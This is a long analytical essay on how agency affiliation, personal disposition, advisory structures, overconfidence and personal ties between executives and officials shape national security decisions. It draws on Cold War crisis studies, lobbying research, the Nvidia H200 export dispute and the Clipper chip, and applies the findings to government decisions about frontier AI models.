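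The comparison also measures only willingness to use force. An official who argues for restraint may still be protecting a budget or trying to keep control of an operation, so the result provides little evidence about whether officials defend their agencies' interests. These officials were also advising a president who could dismiss them. The researcher thinks self-interested advice may be more common at lower levels of government, where the president doesn't hear it.

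### What each agency knows

An adviser's department was a better guide to what the adviser talked about. The researcher labelled 475 passages by hand as military if they dealt with an adversary's forces, or political if they dealt with matters such as its resolve or its leader's support at home. A program learned which words went with each label and matched the hand labels 88 per cent of the time. It then scored everything each of five agencies said in each crisis.

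The State Department's advice was about 60 per cent more likely than other agencies' to be mainly political. The gap is smaller, and could be due to chance, when only agencies advising on the same crisis are compared. It is large again when State is compared with the Pentagon alone. The Joint Chiefs and the civilians at Defense gave mainly political advice in 21 per cent of cases, and State did so more than twice as often. For example, after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, Defense officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbours, while State officials discussed how the Soviet Union would react and what North Korea might say to a diplomatic approach.

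State's advisers also sounded less sure. Words from a list of 96 that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "approximately", made up 5.6 per cent of what they said and 5.0 per cent of what everyone else said. The relative difference is 12 per cent, with a margin of error of 11 points, which barely excludes zero. It rises to 38 per cent, give or take 27, when State's advisers are discussing politics and the Pentagon's are discussing military matters. For example, before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while a senior State official warned that nobody yet knew which side the troops outside the capital were on.

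State Department officials' hedging seems to come mostly from the subject and little from a cautious culture there. When the topic was purely military, they hedged only slightly more than others. Loyalty is harder to assess than tanks because spy planes can't photograph it.

A leader who backs the adviser who sounds more confident may therefore be backing the one with the easier question. Suppose the NSA reports that a frontier model wrote working attack code in 14 of 20 tests, while Commerce says it cannot tell whether foreign hackers will get the model. The NSA will sound more certain because it can count its results, but the decision to restrict the model depends on both answers.

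### What each agency counts as a good reason

Officials with the same information can judge it by different standards. In *Credible To Whom?*, Casler (2021) argues that diplomats and military officers learn different ideas of credibility, or how likely others think a state is to carry out its threats and promises. Diplomats consider whether their country will look firm and reliable, while officers consider whether it has the forces to do what it says. If this is right, diplomats will sometimes be more eager than officers to use force.

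Casler opens with the debate among American officials, between the summer of 1947 and the spring of 1948, over whether to send combat troops to Greece to prevent a communist takeover. Diplomats wanted to send them to signal determination. The Joint Chiefs replied that sending even a token force would be "militarily unsound". President Truman sent military aid and advisers instead. Diplomats and officers split in a similar way over Berlin in 1948, according to SMA's *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2023), a summary of a talk Casler gave to a research programme for the US military. Diplomats wanted to stay in the city because leaving would make the United States look weak, while officers urged withdrawal because they expected to lose if fighting broke out.

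George Marshall complicates the Greek case because he was secretary of state at the time but sided with the generals. Casler counts him among the military officials. Marshall had run the US Army during the Second World War, so his position may have reflected his former job rather than his current one. That is plausible, but like Allison's "baggage", it can explain away almost any failed prediction.

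Archives have another weakness here, because diplomats and military officers in a real crisis have read different cables, whereas an experiment can give them all the same facts. Casler (2025), in *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making*, gave short crisis scenarios to more than 250 US national security officials and also analysed older surveys of foreign policy elites. Diplomats' advice depended on what was at stake for the country's reputation, while military officials' advice depended on the available capabilities. The experiment cannot show why, because people are not assigned to careers at random. The State Department may teach diplomats to focus on reputation, or it may attract people who already do.

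This finding is compatible with the comparison of 61 crises, in which the two departments were about equally aggressive. One reason for the difference is that Casler studied military officers, while the archival comparison used the Pentagon's civilians. Averages can also hide a pattern. For example, State might be more hawkish in ten crises where the country's reputation is at stake but its forces are stretched, and Defense might be more hawkish in ten where forces are ample and nobody's reputation is at risk. The departments would come out equal over all 20 crises, even though anyone who knew the circumstances could have predicted every disagreement.

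The same could happen after a model is found to have a dangerous capability. A Defense official who asks whether troops can rely on the model may oppose taking it offline, then demand restrictions a month later when the developer wants to change how it behaves. The two recommendations would look inconsistent to someone who didn't know that the official had applied the same criterion both times.

### Personal disposition

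Four political scientists used a much larger archive to study individual advisers instead of their agencies. They collected records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, in which 1,134 people spoke. They asked whether hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and whether presidents acted on it.

The researchers needed a measure of hawkishness that was independent of the meetings, because they were trying to explain what people said there. They built one from Cold War surveys that asked members of the American foreign policy elite 15 questions on matters such as containing communism by force. They trained a statistical model to predict the answers from a respondent's biography, including party, decade of birth, education and combat experience, then used it to estimate how each person in the meetings would have answered.

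Advisers who were more hawkish than 80 per cent of the group were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those who were more hawkish than only 20 per cent. The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 of them hostile in some way, from threats to the use of force. The expected number of hostile decisions more than tripled from the most dovish set of advisers to the most hawkish, with each adviser weighted by how much they spoke. An ordinary change of personnel would have a much smaller effect than this shift between extremes.

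The president's own hawkishness had no consistent relationship with these decisions. This is only weak evidence against the view that a leader's wishes explain policy, because the archive covers just eight presidents and one unusual president could distort the result. The evidence against Krasner's assumption that presidents hire people who think as they do is stronger. If he were right, advisers' hawkishness would vary mainly from one administration to the next, but differences between administrations accounted for only 4 to 18 per cent of the variation.

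A president might invite hawkish advisers to a meeting because he has already decided to be tough. To address this, the researchers adjusted for the topic of each meeting. They also looked at senior advisers month by month, regardless of who attended meetings, and found that the United States got into more military disputes when those advisers were more hawkish. Neither check rules out the possibility that a president who already wants a harder line appoints a hawkish secretary of state to carry it out.

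"Disposition" is also a slightly misleading name for what they measured. The biographical details include whether someone was a serving military officer or diplomat, so the estimate of an official's personality includes part of the effect of their agency. The researchers adjusted for the number of people from each department at a meeting, which should remove some of this overlap but probably not all.

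The studies conflict less than they seem to. An adviser's agency is a good guide to what the adviser will know and which objections they will raise, but predicting which policy they will support also requires knowing their general outlook and the details of the case. The details can matter more than agency or outlook. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of it. Three years later, when both men had the same jobs and presumably the same temperaments, Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

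This supports only part of the governmental politics model. Who takes part does seem to affect the decision. But two people from the same department may push in opposite directions, so it isn't enough to count the departments represented.

### Whether the leader hears it

If each agency knows something different, a leader who consults only some of them will miss information the others have. In *Bureaucracies at War*, Tyler Jost argues that this is why states start confrontations that go badly. By his count, states have missed their goals in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War.

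Mastro (2025) reviews Jost's book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* and describes its main categories of advisory system. In an integrated system, the diplomatic, defence and intelligence agencies all advise the leader and can see and challenge each other's work. In a siloed system, they report to the leader separately, so nobody catches their mistakes. In a fragmented system, the leader mostly decides without the agencies, and they stop gathering information that nobody will use. Jost classified the systems of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Countries with integrated systems were significantly less likely to start crises in which they failed to get what they wanted, and the type of system predicted results better than whether the country was a democracy.

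Pakistan shows what can go wrong in a siloed system. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved an incursion into Indian-held territory at Kargil, believing that other countries would not object strongly. Pakistani diplomats knew this was mistaken, but Sharif had no routine for comparing what they knew with the military's advice.

Jost argues that leaders put up with bad systems because good ones are dangerous to them. Well-informed and well-connected officials can embarrass a leader in public or, in some countries, organise a coup. This makes the statistics harder to interpret. An insecure leader may both shut officials out and gamble abroad, so insecurity could cause both the bad system and the failed crisis. Comparisons within one country help somewhat. Jost contrasts Mao Zedong's handling of a crisis over Taiwan in 1962, when he still consulted widely, with the border clash he started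 with the Soviet Union in 1969, after he had cut himself off from his officials. The leader was the same, but by 1969 China was also in the middle of the Cultural Revolution.

Mastro accepts most of the argument but thinks Jost treats information as clearer than it is. Officials are often as ignorant as the leader, or interpret the same reports differently. Leaders may also dismiss an accurate warning because it doesn't fit their beliefs. Mastro adds that crises are short, and that it is unclear which bureaucracies assemble information fastest or how much information is enough. This objection matters a great deal when a bypass is about to leak. Commerce's "is-informed" letter is fast because no other department has to check it, but that lack of checking is also what makes a siloed system risky.

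Scholars have long disputed whether careful procedure leads to better results. Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth (1987) rated American decision making in 19 crises for faults such as failing to consider alternatives, and found that crises with fewer faults tended to end better. David Welch objected in 1989 that they had misjudged the Cuban missile crisis. He argued from newer evidence that Kennedy's advisers had committed many of the listed faults, even though the crisis ended well. With only 19 cases, changing a few ratings can alter the overall finding. Historians also look harder for mistakes after a failure, so the ratings may partly reflect how each crisis ended.

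#### Experienced advisers and inexperienced leaders

A leader can consult every agency and still not know what to ask. Elizabeth Saunders's *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Many of the same people advised both presidents. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, director of the CIA and vice president, while his son George W. Bush had almost no background in foreign policy. If experienced advisers could make up for an inexperienced president, the planning for the two wars should have been about equally good.

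Saunders argues that decision-making was much worse in 2003, for three reasons. Advisers prepare more carefully for a boss who can spot gaps in a plan. They also feel freer to define the problem as they like when the boss cannot. And an inexperienced president finds it politically risky to give a famous dissenter a hearing, so the dissenter is sidelined, as Secretary of State Colin Powell was.

Her evidence for the first two reasons comes from the planning for postwar Iraq. George W. Bush asked his national security adviser, "A humanitarian army is going to follow our army into Iraq, right?" When he asked about postwar plans at a briefing on 5 March 2003, the commander of the invasion answered that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns. Bush seemed satisfied, and few questions followed. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld controlled postwar planning and was free to fit it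 to his own goal of a smaller, leaner military.

On this account, more briefings would not have solved the problem. An expert can bring a listener up to their own level by passing on one missing fact if the subject is simple, but on a complicated subject the listener lacks the background to use that fact. Saunders adds that such background doesn't transfer well between subjects, so running a company or a state government is little help.

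Two wars are a small sample, and these two differed in other ways. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed what Americans feared, and Iraq had deteriorated between the wars. The four researchers who studied the 2,685 meetings also looked for a related effect and did not find it. Hawkish advisers had about as much influence on experienced presidents as on inexperienced ones. That does not refute Saunders, who examines how well a government estimates risks and prepares for them. An experienced president might choose war as often as an inexperienced one but plan it better.

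Almost every leader is a novice in frontier AI. A president or commerce secretary who hears that a model "can be jailbroken" may not know to ask whether rival models fail the same test, or whether the attack code ran. Advisers who don't expect these questions have less reason to find out the answers.

### How sure officials are

Advice passed through good channels can still be wrong. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured how well national security officials judge what they know. The participants were 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all attending one of four advanced military colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most groups, more than nine in ten officials took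 part, so the results don't come from a few volunteers.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true about 57 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did no better when they used words instead of numbers, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

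Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. If an official gives ten statements a 90 per cent chance each and six are true, the score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.33. If the official had said 60 per cent each time, the score would have been (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10, or 0.24. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

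The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent did worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by admitting complete ignorance on every question. The statements officials rated likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Less certainty in every answer would have improved the scores of 96 per cent of officials.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a claim was true. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 questions of this kind, the total averaged 110 per cent, and it was above 100 for 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. Friedman connects this with the American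 analysts who decided in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for ordinary rockets. Analysts consider that explanation more fairly when they have to spread their probabilities over several possibilities.

A report about an AI model usually makes a single claim, such as "this model can help an attacker shut down a water plant". An office can easily guard against reviewers' bias towards agreeing with the claim by asking half of them how likely it is to be true, and the other half how likely it is that the model gives no useful help. The two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%. If they add up to 130%, the reviewers are partly agreeing with whatever they were asked.

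Overconfidence can change what officials decide. Suppose that taking a model offline would do 10 units of harm through lost business and disrupted services, and that leaving it up would do 15 if the danger is real and none if it isn't. A shutdown is justified only if the probability of real danger is above two thirds. An official who puts it at 90 per cent will recommend a shutdown. If the danger is real in only about 60 per cent of the cases where officials say 90, a narrower, less disruptive measure would be better.

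Brief training made officials' estimates more accurate. Friedman gave some officials, chosen at random, a short explanation and a graph showing that earlier participants had been overconfident, on which they spent an average of two minutes. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not seen it, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained group still did worse on average than if they had answered 50 per cent to every question, which would have scored 0.25. Each official took only one survey, so the study does not show whether the improvement would last.

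These were also quick answers to a quiz, and officials would take more care over a real decision. How overconfident people look depends partly on how many surprising facts the quiz contains. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government intelligence analysts, which Friedman cites, found that the analysts were underconfident. A testing team that has spent a week on a model may therefore deserve more trust than these figures suggest, but an official making a quick judgment after a phone call probably doesn't.

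### From military crises to AI models

Of these findings, overconfidence is the most likely to apply to decisions about AI. It appeared in all 19 groups that Friedman tested, among soldiers and civilians, Americans and others, and on nearly every subject. Nothing suggests that AI would be an exception, and officials have less experience with it than with military matters.

Specialised knowledge should carry over to AI decisions too, because it comes from dividing up work, which isn't peculiar to war. A decision made without the Treasury would probably neglect the banks, whoever the secretary is. Casler's finding about professional standards is a less certain guide, because diplomats and officers absorb their standards over whole careers in old institutions, and the government's AI testing offices are only a few years old.

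The measure of hawkishness does not apply to AI. It records attitudes to using force against foreign enemies, and the same attitude could lead to opposite views on AI. An official who fears China may want to restrict a model so that Chinese hackers cannot use it, or to leave the developer alone so that American companies stay ahead. To predict advice on AI, researchers would need to ask officials about AI, preferably before a finding arrives. They could do this during exercises built around an imagined AI crisis.

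The archives also over-represent decisions that had a president's full attention, since the 61 crises are in the sample because the president discussed them. Many findings about AI models will start several levels below the president, and some will go no higher. Officials at those levels have less reason to fear contradiction from above. State and Defense were equally hawkish in front of President Nixon, but that is weak evidence that two offices will be equally fair-minded about which of them gets to test a model.

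The largest gap is that none of these studies measured how officials weigh evidence from a company they are judging, or whether it helps the company if they already know and like the person who calls on its behalf. In the Cold War records, American agencies gathered information about a foreign government that was not in the meeting. With frontier AI, much of the evidence belongs to the developer, which ran the tests, can telephone the officials, may take them to court, and loses money if they decide against it.

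## What personal ties between companies and officials change

An executive who knows an official personally may gain access, credibility, goodwill or the benefits of a shared career. These often occur together, but each would leave different evidence.

Access means getting a hearing at all. It can matter even when the official doubts every word, because the subject has still come to the official's attention. To detect it, a researcher would compare warnings of similar quality from familiar and unfamiliar senders by how senior an official each one reached and how quickly.

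When two companies both get a meeting and present the same kind of test results, one has more credibility if the official acts on its word but asks the other for proof. That advantage should shrink once the government has run its own tests. If it doesn't, the official probably has some other reason to favour the company.

Past dealings can leave an official feeling obliged to a company, perhaps after a donation, or resentful of it, perhaps after a public quarrel like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon's leaders in 2026. Either feeling may be influencing decisions if the official treats the company differently afterward, even though neither the evidence nor the company's access has changed.

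Shared careers can affect decisions even when officials and executives have never met. Officials who came from an industry may think as its executives do, and officials who hope to join it have a reason not to offend anyone there. If the hope of an industry job influences decisions, those decisions should shift as such jobs become more or less attractive.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

Some of the best evidence on personal ties comes from lobbyists who once worked for a US senator. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) compared the revenue these lobbyists generated before and after the senator left office. Revenue fell by 24 per cent immediately and stayed lower for a long time. The senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax or health policy, so the fall is a fair measure of what the connection was worth.

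An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), gives two reasons to doubt that the fall simply reflects senators and their former aides winding down their careers together. The fall did not continue an existing trend, and it also appeared in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly.

Most of the revenue remained after the senator left, so clients were also paying for something else. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tried to separate expertise from connections using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues, and as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaigns.

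Donations are an imperfect measure of personal ties, because a health lobbyist has good reason to donate to whoever sits on the health committee. The researchers therefore looked at what happened when politicians changed committees. If a politician moved from health to defence, the lobbyists connected to that politician became more likely to take up defence work too, which suggests that they were selling their connection as well as their knowledge of health policy.

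But expertise also mattered. Politicians mostly kept up ties with lobbyists from their own party, but they crossed party lines more often for experts. This is consistent with politicians wanting information and not just friendly company.

Connected lobbyists and issue specialists both earned more than other lobbyists, though the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when it was in power. Specialists did not earn more when Congress became more active on their issue, because non-specialists took the extra work. Bertrand and her colleagues also noticed that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy. If AI lobbying follows the same pattern, the recent surge of interest will have brought in many people who know officials but few who know how AI models are tested.

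These studies measure what clients will pay rather than what governments do, and a client might pay well for a meeting that changes nothing. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists how lobbying affects governments' choice of policies among the field's main unresolved problems. The studies also mostly concern Congress, where a member can help a friend by adding a line to a bill. A licensing officer at the Commerce Department has less freedom, although the commerce secretary may have more.

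Clients would pay for either access or credibility, so a lobbyist's revenue also cannot be used to tell the two apart. Bertrand and her colleagues suggest that a connected lobbyist may be valuable because the politician has learned to trust that person.

### Trust, careers and what experts will say in public

Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2012 that leaders treat their personal impressions of a foreign counterpart as evidence of sincerity, although under standard theory they should rely on actions that an insincere counterpart would be unlikely to take. These impressions can be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits, with much better results. Personal impressions are even less suited to judging technical claims, because an executive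 can be sincere about a model and still be mistaken about what it can do.

Evidence on shared careers is thinner. Egerod found in *The Lure of the Private Sector* that sitting US senators were more likely to leave for private jobs when former senators with similar backgrounds were doing well as lobbyists. Egerod's companion paper, *Voting for a Career*, concludes that the revolving door between Congress and industry makes senators' voting more moderate. Politicians seem to notice the market for their services, but senators' voting records can't show whether a Commerce official would go easier on a future employer.

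Careers can also affect what experts are willing to say. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed American foreign policy specialists about China and interviewed 55 people at length. They sent the survey to 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 took part. Just over a fifth said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Interviewees described framing their proposals around threats to make them more persuasive, and worrying that others would think them naive or compromised.

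In an experiment within the survey, half the respondents had to type in their names before answering, and the rest were anonymous. If specialists exaggerate their hostility to China in public, the named group should have given more hawkish answers. There was no clear difference overall, but among the 108 people who reported pressure, giving a name moved several answers a quarter to half a point in the hawkish direction on a five-point scale.

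That result should be treated with caution because it comes from a small group that the researchers had not planned to analyse separately. They asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to give a name may have affected who reported any. Some people also dropped out when asked for their names. The Wire China quotes a sceptic, Eric Sayers of the conservative American Enterprise Institute think tank, who sees general concern about China but lively debate over what to do, for example about American investment there.

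Only 15 respondents were working in government, although 43 per cent of the sample had done so at some point. The study therefore mainly covers the people from whom governments draw their advisers. If some of them hide their doubts, a president who reads their public advice will think experts agree more than they do, and may hear the opposing case only in private conversation. In Washington's debate over selling AI chips to China, the head of the company that sold the chips made that case privately.

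### Nvidia's chips and China

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China for fear that they will help the Chinese military and Chinese AI companies. Nvidia responded by making a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 President Trump's administration stopped sales of the H20 to China too.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, already had access to the president by then. NPR reported that month that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club. But within days Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence for the chip, so the dinner had not spared the H20 from restriction.

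Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Huang had met Trump in Washington shortly before, and met him again in early August. Nvidia and its rival AMD then agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales.

The next decision concerned the H200, a much stronger chip. In early December 2025, Huang was in Washington lobbying senators against a bill that would have made sales to China harder. The National (2025) reported that Trump was still considering whether to allow H200 sales and that some White House officials had national security concerns about the chip. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the government would take 25 per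 cent and that Trump said China's president, Xi Jinping, had responded positively.

Huang later described the bargaining under oath, in an interview with two congressional committees on 1 December 2026. "President Trump started at 50 percent," he said (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang proposed 15 percent, then accepted the president's decision on 25 percent.

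Commerce published rules for the sales in January 2026. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that at a hearing the next day, the White House's top technology adviser defended them, while Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said they would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Kessler, the department's export control chief, then seems to have pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

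Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and Commerce approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals, which ran from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Department of War lists both firms as Chinese military companies. But Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

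By autumn the president and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have wanted different things. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said that Trump had approved new curbs three times and that Lutnick had held them up. Lutnick was also sent a national security warning about Huang, according to *Commerce Department received national security warning on Nvidia CEO affair* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Huang had been in a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company central to a chip-smuggling investigation.

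Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. On the 16th the government issued new export rules, and the next day Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang returned to the job with Trump's help eleven days after resigning. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

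### How much Huang's access explains

Huang had access to the president. According to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026), he named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration and said he had spoken to Trump a handful of times in a year, usually by phone and alone. Trump's part in Huang's return to Nvidia also suggests personal regard, because presidents don't normally help choose who runs a private company.

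The clearest effect of that access is on the government's share. Huang discussed it directly with Trump, and it fell from Trump's opening figure of 50 per cent to 25 per cent. Huang estimates that the Chinese market is worth about $100 billion a year, so each percentage point could be worth up to $1 billion a year to Nvidia. But Trump may have opened at 50 per cent expecting to come down, and nobody knows what share a less familiar executive would have negotiated.

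AMD, a competitor of Huang's company, agreed to the same 15 per cent in 2025, and the January 2026 rules covered its chips too. This suggests that Huang's friendship with the president was not the whole explanation, since friendship alone would have given the government little reason to offer a competitor the same terms. But Huang may still have won the argument and AMD benefited, because a rule written for a class of chips helps every company that makes them.

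Trade negotiations explain the decision to allow sales about as well as Huang's access does. China might have wanted chips as part of a wider deal, and Trump mentioned Xi's reaction in the announcement. If the negotiations drove the decision, policy should tighten when they go badly and loosen when they go well, regardless of Huang's contact with Trump. The small number of chips delivered by July suggests that the concession was worth less to China than it had seemed, but Trump could not have known that in December.

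Revenue explains the fee better than it explains the policy. A president who mainly wanted money could have asked for a share in April 2025 instead of stopping sales. The government also earns nothing from a licence until the chips ship.

Trump may also have come to believe selling chips serves American interests. Huang has long argued that leaving the Chinese market to others would harm the US technology industry, and Fox News' *Nvidia CEO* describes people familiar with Trump's thinking who see the sales as good long-term strategy. The limits on the policy fit this view. Huang told Congress that selling Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, would be good for America (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026), but he had not won permission to sell them despite his access. The repeated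 reversals fit less well, since a settled view of competition with China should not have changed between April and July 2025.

The president's decision could reflect both a considered view and personal access, because Huang may have persuaded the president of that view. Access would then have mattered because it got his argument heard.

If the anonymous accounts of Lutnick's delays are right, the president's wishes do not explain events in late 2026. Huang's relationship with Lutnick may then have been the one that mattered, but Lutnick could equally have had his own reasons to favour the sales.

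Huang's access to Trump probably meant that the president kept hearing the case for sales and that Nvidia got better terms. Trade and Trump's own view of the competition probably mattered at least as much in the decision to allow the sales at all.

#### Why timing is weak evidence

In October 2025 the White House asked Nvidia for $25 million towards Trump's new ballroom, and Nvidia paid. The H200 approval came two months later. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) puts that sequence in its headline. Huang testified that the request did not come from Trump or, as far as he knew, from Lutnick. The payment could have created an obligation, but the timing alone does not show that it influenced the approval.

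Coincidences of this kind are common. Suppose Huang speaks to the president six times a year, and an observer is suspicious of any favourable decision in the two weeks after a call. Those windows cover 84 days, or 23 per cent of the year. If three favourable decisions fell on random dates, the chance that at least one would fall in one of them is 1 − 0.77³, or 54 per cent. Counting donations, dinners and meetings with the commerce secretary as well would raise that chance.

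Executives go to Washington when a decision is near, so a pending decision can cause the meeting. Huang's visit in December 2025 fits that pattern. A better test of the donation would be whether companies that gave did better than companies that refused on decisions already pending when the government asked for donations.

New rules followed within days of Huang's resignation, but this is weaker evidence that a personal tie mattered than the lobbying studies provide. Those studies examine connections that suddenly disappear, as when a senator leaves office unexpectedly for reasons that have little to do with the lobbyist's clients. The affair that led to Huang's resignation was itself a reason to tighten controls, and the press reports about Lutnick came out in the same week. Either could have led to the rules even if Huang had stayed.

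Better records might settle some of this. Huang testified that he routinely removes messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. The committee's chairmen, who are critical of him, counted 138 times that he answered "I do not recall". Missing messages are a reason to keep investigating, but their absence is not evidence of what they contained.

### When a personal tie carries technical information

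Personal ties can also improve a decision. A written finding may pass through several offices on its way up, and each one shortens it. If four offices each have an 80 per cent chance of keeping an important caveat, the caveat reaches the top only 41 per cent of the time. A tester who knows an engineer at the company can phone and ask whether the attack code ran, or whether the repair also blocks a reworded request. Formal channels handle such exchanges badly because each question depends on the answer to the previous one.

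Ties between chief executives and presidents are less useful for this purpose. Huang described his role as explaining things to the president, and he no doubt knows the chip market well, but he told the committees that he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwell chips. That is close to what a president weighing the sales would most need to know. Andy Jassy of Amazon, who reportedly called the White House about Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, was also some distance from the people who had run the tests.

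Formal channels are sometimes enough to get technical facts to officials. On 18 July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Commerce about the H20 chip, citing reports that Tencent had used H20s to train a large AI model. The committee calculated that about 4,550 of them would make a supercomputer under US rules, where the threshold was 200 petaflops, or 200 quadrillion calculations a second. Any expert could have checked the calculation, but the administration still agreed the following month to let the sales go ahead.

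An official who takes a call from a familiar executive can get information quickly and still guard against a biased account. The official can ask for the test results in writing the same day, send them to the government's own testers, and let the company on the other side reply before anyone drafts an order.

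## Two encryption disputes: the Clipper chip and the San Bernardino iPhone

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It protects bank transfers but hides criminals' calls from wiretaps, and American agencies have disagreed for decades about how much encryption the public should have. Two of those disagreements are unusually well documented. In the 1990s the government promoted a chip called Clipper that would let investigators unscramble telephone calls, and campaigners later obtained some internal memos. In 2016 the FBI took Apple to court over a locked iPhone, and the Justice Department's inspector general later interviewed the officials involved.

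### AT&T's telephone device

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had approved. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The officials persuaded AT&T to replace it with a version that used the Clipper chip.

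Clipper's cipher was stronger than DES, but its design gave the government a way to decrypt calls. DES keys are 56 bits long and Clipper's were 80, so anyone guessing had about 16.8 million times as many keys to try. Each chip had a permanent key, and two government custodians would each hold half of it. Neither half worked alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number along with the key for that call, which was encrypted with the permanent key. An investigator with a court order could collect the two halves, recover the call's key and listen in.

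FBI director William Sessions told the National Security Council in *Clipper Encryption* (1993) that the NSA had developed the chip at the Justice Department's request. Attorney General William Barr had recused himself in November 1992 and left Sessions to deal with AT&T, so the head of an agency that relied on wiretaps ran the negotiations. Sessions expected the government to buy 9,000 of the devices for about $9 million.

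The NSA may have started work on the spare-key system before AT&T's product created a need for it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the NSA had begun more than three years earlier (GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993)). Blaze, however, remembers the NSA hurriedly drawing up the plans once officials heard about AT&T's product. If the GAO is right, the agencies used a tool they already had, much as the Air Force did over Cuba.

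They also kept the plan going through a change of president. In the FBI memo *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600*, dated 23 December 1992, an official named J. R. Davis urged Sessions to make "one last effort" to get approval from President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser. Davis worried that if news of the chip got out before Bill Clinton's team had approved it, the team might disavow it to avoid controversy. FBI officials briefed Clinton's National Security Council staff six days after his inauguration, and the White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993.

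Clinton did not give the agencies everything they wanted. In February, Sessions had sent the White House *Encryption* (1993), a paper by the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department. It warned that technical fixes would work only if the law required them in all encryption products. Clinton made Clipper voluntary, and his administration said it would not propose a law limiting other encryption. This looks like the compromise the governmental politics model predicts. But a president who wanted both wiretaps and a growing computer industry might have chosen the same policy without any bargaining.

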